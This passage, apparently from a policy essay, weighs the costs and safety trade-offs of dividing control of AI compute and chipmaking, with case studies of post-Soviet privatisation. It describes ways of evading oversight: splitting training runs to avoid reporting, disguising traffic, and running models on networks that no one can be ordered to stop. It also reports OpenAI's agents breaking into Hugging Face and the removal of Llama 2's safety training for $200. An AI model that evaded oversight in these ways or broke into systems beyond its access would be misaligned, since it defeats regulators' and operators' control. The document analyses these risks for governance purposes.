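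Training across many sites could weaken the power of grid operators and local councils to refuse data centres. A refusal can delay a company's whole plan if it needs one enormous site, but if it can train across ten smaller ones, losing one removes only a tenth of its compute. DiLoCo came from a laboratory owned by Google, the largest owner of AI compute, and Kryś and colleagues expect big companies to adopt any improvement that decentralised projects make.

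Decentralised training could still help middle-sized owners act as a counterweight. If all seven of Europe's planned gigafactories reached their minimum full size, they would together have 600,000 H100 equivalents. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed for three months, they could train one model with about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations. Even if dividing the work made training a third less efficient than on a single cluster, the effective total would be about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Each operator could also withdraw its machines if it objected to how the others planned to use the model.

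That depends on the gigafactories being built and on their operators agreeing to give up other customers for three months. It would also require a few large sites with fast connections, which is closer to what Google already does than to a network of volunteers. Open networks of smaller owners are more likely to produce models that trail the frontier but that no single company can withdraw. Regulators may also find such training harder to detect or stop.

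## What divided control costs in efficiency

Training one model across machines connected over the internet wastes some of their computing power, and critics of decentralisation expect similar waste wherever control is divided. Chip plants, data centres and frontier models have large fixed costs, which a bigger producer can spread over more output.

Divided control is most inefficient for AI models, because a developer pays for training once and can then copy the weights for almost nothing. If five developers each spend $1 billion training similar models, they pay $5 billion for what one developer could have made for $1 billion. If they have only $1 billion between them, each trains with a fifth of the compute, and all five models will probably be worse than a single model trained with the full budget.

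The data centre a newcomer needs also keeps getting bigger. *Compute at Scale* (2023) judged that a data centre of 10 to 100 megawatts could host a major training run, but within two years the largest runs needed more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The Observer article on data centres, which favours smaller sites, accepts part of this objection. It argues that most of the forces behind giant sites only make smaller ones more expensive, but that having enough capacity for the next training run is all-or-nothing.

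### Small data centres and large ones

*How scale and occupancy shape data center and colo economics* (Rogers, 2026) gives average American building costs from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. Sites of 1 to 5 megawatts cost $13 million per megawatt, those of 5 to 20 megawatts cost $11.7 million, and those of 20 megawatts or more cost $10.3 million. The smallest sites therefore cost 26 per cent more per megawatt than the largest.

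The building is only part of a data centre's cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a frontier data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware. If the other $14 billion rose by 26 per cent, splitting a gigawatt among more than 200 tiny sites would add about 8 per cent to the total. Ten owners with 100 megawatts each would all be in the cheapest group. The figures don't show whether costs keep falling far above 20 megawatts, but McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* finds that most large campuses repeat the same building, each with its own backup systems, and so miss some of the possible savings.

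Large sites also waste less electricity. Engineers measure this by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a site uses divided by the amount that reaches its computers. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 when every site counts equally and 1.36 when larger sites count for more. A site at 1.52 uses 12 per cent more electricity than one at 1.36 for the same computing. But electricity is cheap compared with chips. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* cites a Foxconn estimate that electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs $1.3 billion a year, so using 12 per cent more would add about $150 million.

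The difference in staffing is bigger. According to *Cloud Computing and Electricity* (2020), one administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers in a very large data centre but only about 140 in a medium-sized one. Automation may have changed those numbers since.

The largest owners aren't always the cheapest builders. In *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, Loizeau (2026) reports that newer companies specialising in AI clouds build for roughly half the capital cost per megawatt of conventional cloud sites. He warns that these savings may not last under future AI workloads.

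### A second set of chip plants

TSMC's expansion in Arizona is the best evidence of what it costs to duplicate advanced chipmaking. In July 2026 the company raised its planned investment there from $165 billion to $265 billion. Estimates of the extra cost vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

TSMC's finance chief told CNBC that building a fab costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive* reports a TechInsights estimate that processing a wafer costs less than 10 per cent more in Arizona. Both could be right, because much of a fab's cost is machines, which sell for about the same price everywhere. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) adds that high estimates often reflect the first fab at a new site with an inexperienced workforce, so later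 fabs should cost less.

The research firm SemiAnalysis found a far bigger gap for 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. World Journal's *台積電美廠毛利比台灣低了近8倍 分析師這樣說* reports the firm's figures for gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, as 62 per cent in Taiwan and 8 per cent in Arizona. A wafer selling for $100 would therefore cost $38 to make in Taiwan and $92 in Arizona, or 142 per cent more. Wccftech attributes much of the gap to scale, since a fab that makes a quarter as many wafers must recover about four times as much of its construction and equipment cost from each. The gap should narrow as the Arizona fabs produce more. One critic thinks SemiAnalysis got the Taiwanese figure for construction and equipment costs wrong.

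| What the estimate measures | United States compared with Taiwan | Source of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building a fab | Four to five times as much | TSMC |
| Processing a wafer | Less than 10% more | TechInsights |
| Producing a TSMC chip | 20% to 50% more | Morningstar |
| Making a 5-nanometre wafer in 2025 | About 142% more | SemiAnalysis |

The Morningstar estimate comes from Formosa Deportiva's *Trumps push for American-made AI chips hits TSMCs margins*, a copy of a CNBC report. Even the higher estimates of the increase in wafer costs would add little to the cost of AI. Foundries account for only 3 to 4 per cent of a data centre's capital cost, according to Bernstein's analysis in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Wafers that cost 50 per cent more would raise that capital cost by at most 2 per cent, and a 142 per cent increase would raise it by less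 than 6 per cent.

Arizona, though, is a second site that TSMC still controls. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said it expected its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. It can easily afford this with a margin of 67.7 per cent. In an earlier call, reproduced by Stock Alarm, it said its larger overall scale had made the reduction smaller than expected.

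An independent newcomer would have no such cushion. TechSpot puts the cost of building and equipping one 2-nanometre fab at $25 billion to $35 billion. TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach full production. A newcomer would also have to pay for research that TSMC has already done, and might never match TSMC's yields.

### When every supplier can say no

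Vertical division has a separate cost, even if no plant has to be duplicated. In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot imagined one owner of all the copper and another of all the zinc, both selling to brass makers who need the two together. Each owner sets a price without considering how it affects the other's sales, so the brass makers pay more than a single owner of both metals would charge.

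Suppose each unit of compute needs one unit of chips and one of electricity, and neither costs anything to produce. Customers will buy a quantity *Q* at a combined price of *P* = 1 − *Q*. A single owner of both inputs maximises its profit, *Q*(1 − *Q*), by selling 1/2 at a price of 1/2.

If A owns the chips and charges *a*, while B owns the electricity and charges *b*, customers buy 1 − a − b and A earns a(1 − a − b). A earns most by setting a = (1 − b)/2, and B earns most by setting b = (1 − a)/2. Both conditions hold only when each charges 1/3, which makes the combined price 2/3 and sales 1/3. With *n* owners, each charges 1/(n + 1) and total sales are 1/(n + 1).

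| Number of owners | Combined price, inputs needed together | Quantity sold, inputs needed together | Owners' combined profit | Quantity sold if all owned the same input instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 3/4 |

The last column comes from Cournot's model of competition, in which owners of the same input each choose how much to sell. In these models, horizontal division therefore raises output and vertical division lowers it.

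To see why a second veto raises the price, suppose A and B each charge 1/4, for the same total of 1/2 that a single owner would charge, and each earn 0.125. If A raises its price to 3/8, sales fall from 1/2 to 3/8, but A's profit rises to 0.141. B loses the same number of sales without a higher price, so its profit falls to 0.094. B has the same reason to raise its own price, so both end up charging more than would maximise their combined profit. A third owner adds another price increase, partly at the others' expense.

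If A and B merged, they would lower the price to 1/2, and both they and their customers would gain. But the merger would also remove one independent holder's power to refuse. A and B could keep that power and reach the same total price by contract if they agreed to charge 1/4 each and each kept the right to refuse a customer who broke stated safety conditions. If the contract instead guaranteed supply whatever the customer did, they would give up the power to refuse.

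How much AI use the world would lose depends on how customers respond to prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tentatively estimates that a 1 per cent rise in the price of using language models cuts use by slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run. On that estimate, the price increase caused by moving from one owner to two would cut use by a little over a quarter, compared with a third in Cournot's model. In practice, suppliers often negotiate quantities as well as prices, which should reduce the loss. But if they can't agree, the loss could easily exceed the cost of duplicating chip plants.

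### A slower bloc and a faster rival

These losses of efficiency matter more if a rival avoids them. Suppose two blocs start with equal output, and one divides control of its resources and grows more slowly as a result. If the concentrated bloc's economy doubles every 30 years and the divided one's every 33, the divided bloc has 49.5 per cent of their combined output after ten years. If AI shortens those doubling times to 1 year and 1.1 years, the divided bloc's share after ten years is about 35 per cent. Even a one-off loss of output could make its share shrink over time, because under the growth equation discussed earlier, a smaller economy grows more slowly.

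The bloc that divided control would then have protected itself from domination by its own companies but would face domination by the other bloc. Each major power therefore has a reason to wait until the others divide control too.

The objection is weaker for a bloc with a large lead. At the end of 2025, American companies owned roughly 14 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. If dividing control made American compute 10 per cent less productive, the effective ratio would still be about 13 to 1. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* argues that "the free world" still has the energy, capital, talent and industry to win. Those countries could divide control among themselves and still have more resources than any single rival, if they kept working together. A country that is behind has much less room for waste and may concentrate its resources to catch up.

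### What competition gives back

The objection also assumes that the concentrated bloc grows faster, but a monopolist can charge too much and has less reason to improve. Of the replies to the objection, the claim that competition lowers prices has the best quantitative support. In a 2026 article, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that the price of a given level of AI ability had fallen roughly a thousandfold. They also found that models with openly available weights cost about 90 per cent less than comparable closed ones, and that the leading developers changed often.

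*How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, offers one explanation. In its model, customers who value AI least switch to a cheap open model, and the closed developer cuts prices for those who value it moderately to keep them from switching too.

Better chips and training methods also pushed prices down, so competition caused only part of the fall. Prices fell while a few companies owned most of the compute, which suggests that many developers can compete without anyone dividing ownership of the data centres.

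Competition in chip design could save more than a second set of chip plants would cost. According to Bernstein, if AI chips earned a margin of around 50 per cent, as some custom chips do, the same money would buy nearly 19 per cent more server racks.

The evidence that competition spurs invention is more mixed. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that British companies patented most at intermediate levels of competition. Companies with little competition had less need to innovate, while in very competitive industries, companies that had fallen behind expected too little profit from catching up. If AI chips follow the same pattern, moving from one dominant designer to three or four might speed up invention, but moving to thirty might not.

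### Spare capacity and local knowledge

Divided ownership can leave spare capacity that keeps services running during an outage or embargo. But a data centre that is four-fifths full costs 25 per cent more per unit of capacity used than a full one. Rogers finds that occupancy affects costs more than size does. If a fifth of the chips are idle as well, the 25 per cent increase applies to the whole $44 billion per gigawatt. Owners can reduce the waste by giving spare chips work that they can stop in an emergency.

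The benefit is much less certain because nobody knows how likely an embargo is. Suppose a customer can contract for backup chips at 50 per cent above the normal price, and that chips would sell for five times the normal price in a year when a blockade closed Taiwan's ports. The contract costs the customer an extra half of the normal price per chip in an ordinary year and saves 3.5 times the normal price in a blockade year. On average, it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a blockade is above 0.5 / (0.5 + 3.5) = 12.5 per cent. The threshold would be 2.5 per cent if backup chips cost only 10 per cent more, and about 35 per cent if they cost 142 per cent more.

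An analyst at Morningstar told CNBC that TSMC's customers had increasingly sought plants in different places since Covid disrupted supplies. TSMC's American fabs might keep running during a blockade of Taiwan but still not protect customers if TSMC itself refused to sell to them.

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason for dividing control in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and the people who have it can't easily pass it on to a central planner. For example, a local data-centre operator may know that a nearby factory is closing and will free up a grid connection. *The Intelligence Curse* uses this argument to oppose letting a few AI systems run society centrally.

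Hayek did not quantify his argument, and AI may weaken it by gathering and using far more local information than human planners could. A large company can also let local managers make decisions while keeping ownership. Drago and Laine accept that AI agents able to do a whole job alone may eventually outcompete systems that leave parts of the job to people.

### How much safety would justify the cost

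Peterson and colleagues would accept slower decisions in return for a lower risk of tyranny, but they don't estimate how much slower decisions would be or how far the risk would fall. If, for illustration, the risk of tyranny is 20 per cent and life under it would be worth a fifth as much as life in freedom, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

If dividing control means losing 2 per cent of everything people value, it is worthwhile only when it cuts the risk of tyranny from 20 per cent to below about 18 per cent. If the loss is 10 per cent, the risk must fall to about 8 per cent. If the loss is more than 16 per cent, dividing control isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely. A larger loss would be acceptable to anyone who thinks tyranny is more likely, or worse, than these figures assume.

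A small reduction in the risk of concentrated AI power could therefore justify building a second set of chip plants, or having ten large data-centre owners instead of one. Dividing control among several monopolists who each hold a veto would have to reduce the risk much more to be justified, unless contracts kept their prices down.

Divided control may not attract buyers even if it is worthwhile, the same problem Peterson and colleagues saw with secure software. A company that pays extra for an independent chip supplier bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the protection from tyranny. Governments would probably have to fund divided control or require it.

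## Whether many holders can coordinate on safety

Dividing control makes domination harder, but it also requires more actors to use AI responsibly. A company with a tenth of the world's compute can't rule everyone else, yet it might build a model that helps terrorists make a bioweapon.

### Two risks that move in opposite directions

Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of acting badly, independently of the others. A single holder could then either dominate everyone or cause a catastrophe through misuse, so each risk is 10 per cent. With ten equal holders, domination takes at least six acting badly together:

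Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10 ≈ 0.015 per cent

But the chance that at least one acts badly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

| Equal holders | Chance that a majority act badly | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.015% | 65% |
| 20 | 0.00007% | 88% |

The comparison depends on whether one holder's share is enough to cause a catastrophe. If causing one takes more than a fifth of the world's compute, at least three of the ten must combine, and the chance of that is about 7 per cent. Ten holders would then be safer than one on both counts.

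One holder's share of compute is probably more than enough for some kinds of misuse. A tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was more than OpenAI was using. Specialised models need far less. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Many more than ten holders might be able to train a similar model for designing viruses.

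Independence between holders matters just as much. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that one cause, such as a shared software flaw or a government order, makes all ten act badly at once. If each holder's total risk is still 10 per cent, the chance that a majority act badly rises from 0.015 per cent to about 5 per cent. The chance that at least one does falls to 45 per cent, because failures now tend to happen together.

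### The case for few holders

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gives the most general argument for tight control. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

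Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

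Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. If a million people could each make one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one of them would is 63 per cent. Ten vetted companies, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, have a combined chance of only 1 per cent. His argument is therefore much stronger against putting dangerous AI on every laptop than against dividing data centres among ten large owners.

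He considers extremely effective policing and strong global governance as remedies. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that despots could use such a system, and that a captured world government might never allow change. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that the remedies are worth their dangers. But adopting them in full would create the concentrated power that dividing control is meant to prevent.

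Well-meaning holders can also cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Even if all the members want what is best for everyone, the group will act too often when each relies on their own judgement, because a single member who overestimates the action's value can go ahead alone.

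Suppose ten laboratories are each deciding whether to publish a powerful model's weights, and publication would do harm. If each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication beneficial, there is about an 82 per cent chance that at least one publishes. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. If the laboratories published only when at least six of the ten agreed, the chance would fall to about 0.2 per cent. This rule requires all ten to accept the group's decision, including any that feel sure the others are wrong.

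Competition can make developers less careful too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build the first very powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and whoever finishes first either succeeds or causes a disaster. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses this level of safety:

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

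Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, to 1, when it considers that as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. If *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams take full precautions, four teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster and ten face 80 per cent.

In the model, the danger also rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut back on safety to catch up.

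But *n* counts developers, not owners of compute. Ten data-centre companies that only rent out their machines add no teams to the race. Divided control could also reduce enmity between teams, because losing matters less if the winner can't dominate everyone. With ten teams, enmity would have to fall from 1 to 0.2 to restore full precautions. Nobody knows whether dividing control would reduce it that much.

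### Regulation that relies on concentration

Having few suppliers also helps regulators. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips and keep them from buyers, and very few companies can make them. Governments could therefore keep a register of AI chips, require reports of large training runs and deny compute to developers who break the rules. These measures would hardly affect ordinary computer users, since AI data-centre chips were only about 1 in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022.

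The need to coordinate on safety is mainly an argument for concentrated chip production. If nearly every advanced chip comes from TSMC, inspectors can trace each one to its buyer, whether there are five buyers or fifty. A second independent chipmaker would give inspectors another source to watch, and one in a country that refused inspections could supply anyone. Having few developers also helps. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) points out that regulators then have fewer companies to oversee and can leave harmless ones alone.

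Compute rules are likely to weaken as AI becomes cheaper. Kembery cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, for example from $100 million to $100,000. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from a few developers with huge data centres, as long as extra compute keeps improving models. If so, compute rules would help more against domination than against misuse, because dominating requires staying ahead of everyone else, while making a bioweapon requires only a fixed level of AI ability, which gets cheaper every year.

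Training a model across many sites makes the training harder to detect. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer avoids reporting a large run by splitting it into smaller jobs at different cloud companies. The companies would have to share information to notice. Traffic between the jobs might not reveal the connection, because it can be infrequent and a developer could change its timing to disguise the pattern. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

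Shutting a model down could also become harder. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without a central operator might train and run models, leaving no obvious person or company that could be ordered to stop. They still expect export controls on chips to matter, because the new training methods don't reduce the amount of compute a model needs.

### Attempts at restraint in 2026

A few American companies led frontier AI in 2026, and several tried to slow down. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Each company acted alone, and neither pause required competitors to do the same.

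On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared.

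On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

These efforts were probably easier to organise because there were so few leading developers. One essay drew public replies from three rivals within days, and six signatures covered most of the leading American developers. But none of the promises legally obliged anyone to slow down, and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

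Anthropic had already shown why such promises are fragile. In February it dropped a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race model predicts this behaviour, which occurred with only a handful of leading teams. One year's events are not enough to tell whether twenty teams would have done worse.

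### Making each holder less dangerous

Better defences against misuse could weaken the case for limiting AI to a few holders. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that societies should build such defences instead of locking AI down, because a lockdown would give a few people control over both technology and the economy. They also expect that a serious AI disaster would lead governments to seize that control, so anyone who wants AI to stay decentralised has a strong reason to prevent such a disaster.

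Recommended defences against engineered pandemics include checking who buys dangerous biological materials, screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing wastewater for spreading pathogens. Ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems could kill germs that got past these checks. AI could defend against hacking by rewriting old, insecure software and helping engineers prove mathematically that new code behaves as intended.

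If defences stop nine out of ten attempts to cause a catastrophe, and ten holders each have a 10 per cent chance of making an attempt, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. That is slightly below the 10 per cent risk from one holder without the defences. Three independent layers of defence that each stop 54 per cent of attempts would together stop nine out of ten. The same defences would cut a single holder's misuse risk to 1 per cent, but they might do nothing to stop that holder from dominating everyone else.

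However, the defences have to be ready before the dangerous ability spreads, and many of the biological defences need government support. Drago and Laine want governments to fund defensive technology on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid vaccines, and to require DNA companies to check their customers. So although their plan avoids central control of AI, it still needs a government that can make companies follow rules.

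### Local control under common rules

Alex Chalmers defends a mix of local and central control in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. He criticises proposals to replace large AI companies with community-owned models, because someone would still have to pay for the compute, set technical standards and settle disputes. He doubts that communities could do this by voluntary agreement.

Chalmers would let bodies with specialist knowledge govern most uses of AI. For example, oncologists would set rules for AI in cancer care, and insurers could charge clinics more for ignoring those rules. States, alone or together, would handle the few problems that local bodies can't, such as protecting frontier models from theft and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Belshaw calls this approach "bounded decentralisation" in *The concentration of power in AI labs*.

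A commenter on the essay objected that professions might call a technology unsafe just to protect their jobs. Chalmers accepts that specialist bodies cannot end the concentration of frontier AI development, however many there are. These bodies can refuse to use a company's product, but that does little to stop the company from using its own model to seize power.

His main evidence comes from the American political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. Many economists had expected users to ruin any resource that neither the state nor a private owner controlled. Ostrom found communities in Switzerland, Spain, Japan and the Philippines that had managed shared resources successfully, sometimes for centuries. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations divide the water in each canal, and a tribunal that meets weekly in Valencia settles disputes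 between communities.

Ostrom also found many failures. Compute has only some of the features that the lasting arrangements shared:

| What the lasting arrangements had | How compute compares |
| --- | --- |
| The people who use the resource make the rules and bear the consequences | Owners could make the rules, but a catastrophe would harm everyone |
| Users notice violations during their ordinary work | Owners can't see what rivals run in their data centres |
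| Several overlapping checks back one another up | Chipmakers, cloud companies, auditors and governments could each check |
| Higher-level bodies support local ones | Some countries have AI rules, but no world authority can enforce them |

Mistakes are also easier to recover from when farmers share water. If someone takes too much, the neighbours lose part of a crop, punish the offender and improve the rules. A group of AI developers might not get the chance to improve its rules after an engineered pandemic. Ostrom's work gives good reason to think that many holders can govern everyday uses of compute together, but much less reason to rely on the same methods for the most dangerous training runs.

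### Approval by several parties

Large training runs could require permission from several parties, whoever owned the machines. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving digital votes and vetoes to regulators, independent auditors or an international body. One version might work like this:

1. A developer describes the planned run, including its size, purpose and safety precautions.
2. Each approver reviews the plan and, if satisfied, signs it with a secret digital key.
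3. The AI chips check the signatures against a protected list of approvers.
4. The chips start the run only if they find enough valid signatures, and stop if the permission expires.

Requiring owners to approve each other's large runs divides the decision about how to use compute as well as the compute itself. If there were ten equal owners and any large run needed consent from at least six, one bad owner couldn't start a dangerous large run alone. On the earlier assumptions, the risk from such runs would fall from 65 per cent to 0.015 per cent. But approval wouldn't cover small models or finished ones. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat for $200, using a single chip.

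The number of signatures required also matters. Suppose each of five approvers independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous run and the same chance of rejecting a safe one.

| Signatures required | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimous approval is very safe, but it gives every approver a veto that they could use to demand favours or hold back a competitor. Sastry and colleagues say that requiring approval could spread power, but warn that it could also give an enormous amount of it to everyone with a veto. Approvers also need enough information to judge a run, which could expose trade secrets. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let a developer show that a run meets certain rules without revealing anything else about it.

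Sastry and colleagues compare shared control of AI chips to nuclear weapon locks that need several authorised people to open them. But those people normally work for one government, while rival companies or countries would have to trust hardware that one of them might have designed. Anyone able to change the chips' software or the list of approvers could bypass everyone else.

Countries could share control more completely by building frontier AI in a joint project, like the European physics laboratory CERN. Sastry and colleagues suggest that members could build trust by raising their contributions step by step, since a country that has committed most of its resources can't easily hide an equally large project at home. But they warn that an oppressive government might capture the joint project and gain a monopoly.

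Hardware that requires several parties to approve its use is still at an early stage. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and its feasibility unproven. Some of the parts exist. Nvidia's H100 and later AI chips can produce a signed report that lets a customer check that the chip is genuine and running approved low-level software, but this doesn't by itself prevent the chip from running an unapproved job. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have them, and no major chipmaker appears to sell an AI chip that needs outside signatures before it will join a large training run. Even if one started selling such chips, those already in data centres would lack this control.

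## How divided control is captured

A rule that six of ten owners must approve every large training run gives no protection if one actor directs six of them. This can happen when owners sell their shares, let a manager decide for them, or all depend on one supplier, or when local elites take over the local institutions that hold control. Only a sale changes the ownership records, so the other kinds of capture are harder to spot.

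### Selling the shares

From October 1992 Russia offered every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization* puts the total at 148 million. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles and cost 25 roubles, about 5 cents. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), economists whose ideas helped to shape the programme, report that people had collected almost 97 per cent of the vouchers by the end of January 1993. Owners could bid for shares at auction, hand the voucher to an investment fund or sell it. Vouchers sold for less than $10 in the spring of 1993 and more than $20 by early November.

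The shares were very cheap. By the end of June, bidders had paid vouchers worth about $150 million for 3 per cent of Russian industry, which valued all of it at about $5 billion. ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 employees, was valued at $16 million. Outdated factories explained only part of the low prices. Boycko and colleagues concluded that buyers expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99 per cent of the value before outside shareholders got anything.

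Most of the shares never reached the public auctions. Workers and managers could choose how to privatise their company, and in 78 per cent of companies they chose to buy 51 per cent of the voting shares, at a price that inflation had made very low. The average auction then offered only about a fifth of a company. In a small survey of managers' own reports, insiders ended up with 70 per cent of the shares on average. Some managers also tried to keep outsiders away. The managers of one Moscow hotel disguised its name before the auction, presumably to buy more shares cheaply.

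Investment funds might have given small shareholders more influence, but the funds also had little. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds*, about 500 funds collected 23.2 per cent of the vouchers but got only 5.7 per cent of the shares, because they had to bid at open auctions while insiders bought at lower prices in closed ones. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 funds for *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* and found that the funds had little influence over the companies they invested in. There were exceptions, such as ZIL, where shareholders complained in 1994 that they had received no dividend, and a new board dismissed the director.

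Managers could also take a company's assets without owning many shares, for instance by selling its products cheaply to a firm of their own. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but their paper *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) argues that it leads to massive self-dealing unless a country already has good ways to control self-dealing.

The later "loans for shares" scheme is more notorious. In 1995 and 1996 a handful of well-connected businessmen lent the government money and acquired stakes in major companies. Fifteen years later, in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, Daniel Treisman agreed that the scheme looked corrupt, but found that the stakes were a small part of the market and that Soviet-era managers had gained more than the "oligarchs". Even so, Guriev and Rachinsky reported in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* that a small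 number of tycoons controlled a substantial share of the economy a decade after the vouchers.

Insiders had first claim on most of the shares in Russia's voucher privatisation. A ban on selling vouchers would therefore have changed little, although people often blame the outcome on citizens who sold theirs for almost nothing. A plan to divide compute equally could fail the same way if existing owners and managers could buy half of it first.

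### What the Czechs and Poles did differently

In the Czech Republic, people paid about $35 for their vouchers and most handed them to investment funds, some of which promised a tenfold return. Funds collected about 72 per cent of the vouchers' bidding points in the first round. This gave them enough shares to control company managers, but often nobody controlled the funds. Fund operators and managers moved assets out of companies, a practice Czechs began to call "tunnelling". Viktor Kožený, who founded the best-known group of funds, left the country, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence.

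Peterson and colleagues cite Poland's scheme as a possible model for sharing out resources in space. The Polish government put 512 companies into the programme and set up the 15 funds itself. In each company, one lead fund received 33 per cent of the shares, the other 14 funds shared 27 per cent, workers received 15 per cent and the state kept 25 per cent. The lead fund therefore needed either the state or at least nine other funds to form a majority.

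This division was better than Russia's at keeping managers in check, but it didn't last. Many Poles sold their certificates. Banks and other investors bought large blocks of shares in the funds and merged several of them. Critics complained that the firms managing the funds earned high fees while many of the companies did badly. Peterson and colleagues describe the design of the Polish scheme but not these results. Competing trusts for space or compute would need rules to stop one investor from buying several of them.

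Russia's reformers had considered funds like Poland's and rejected them. Boycko and colleagues say the reformers mainly feared that politicians would gain influence over large state-sponsored funds. The reformers also expected managers to block any plan that gave them powerful shareholders.

### Letting someone else decide

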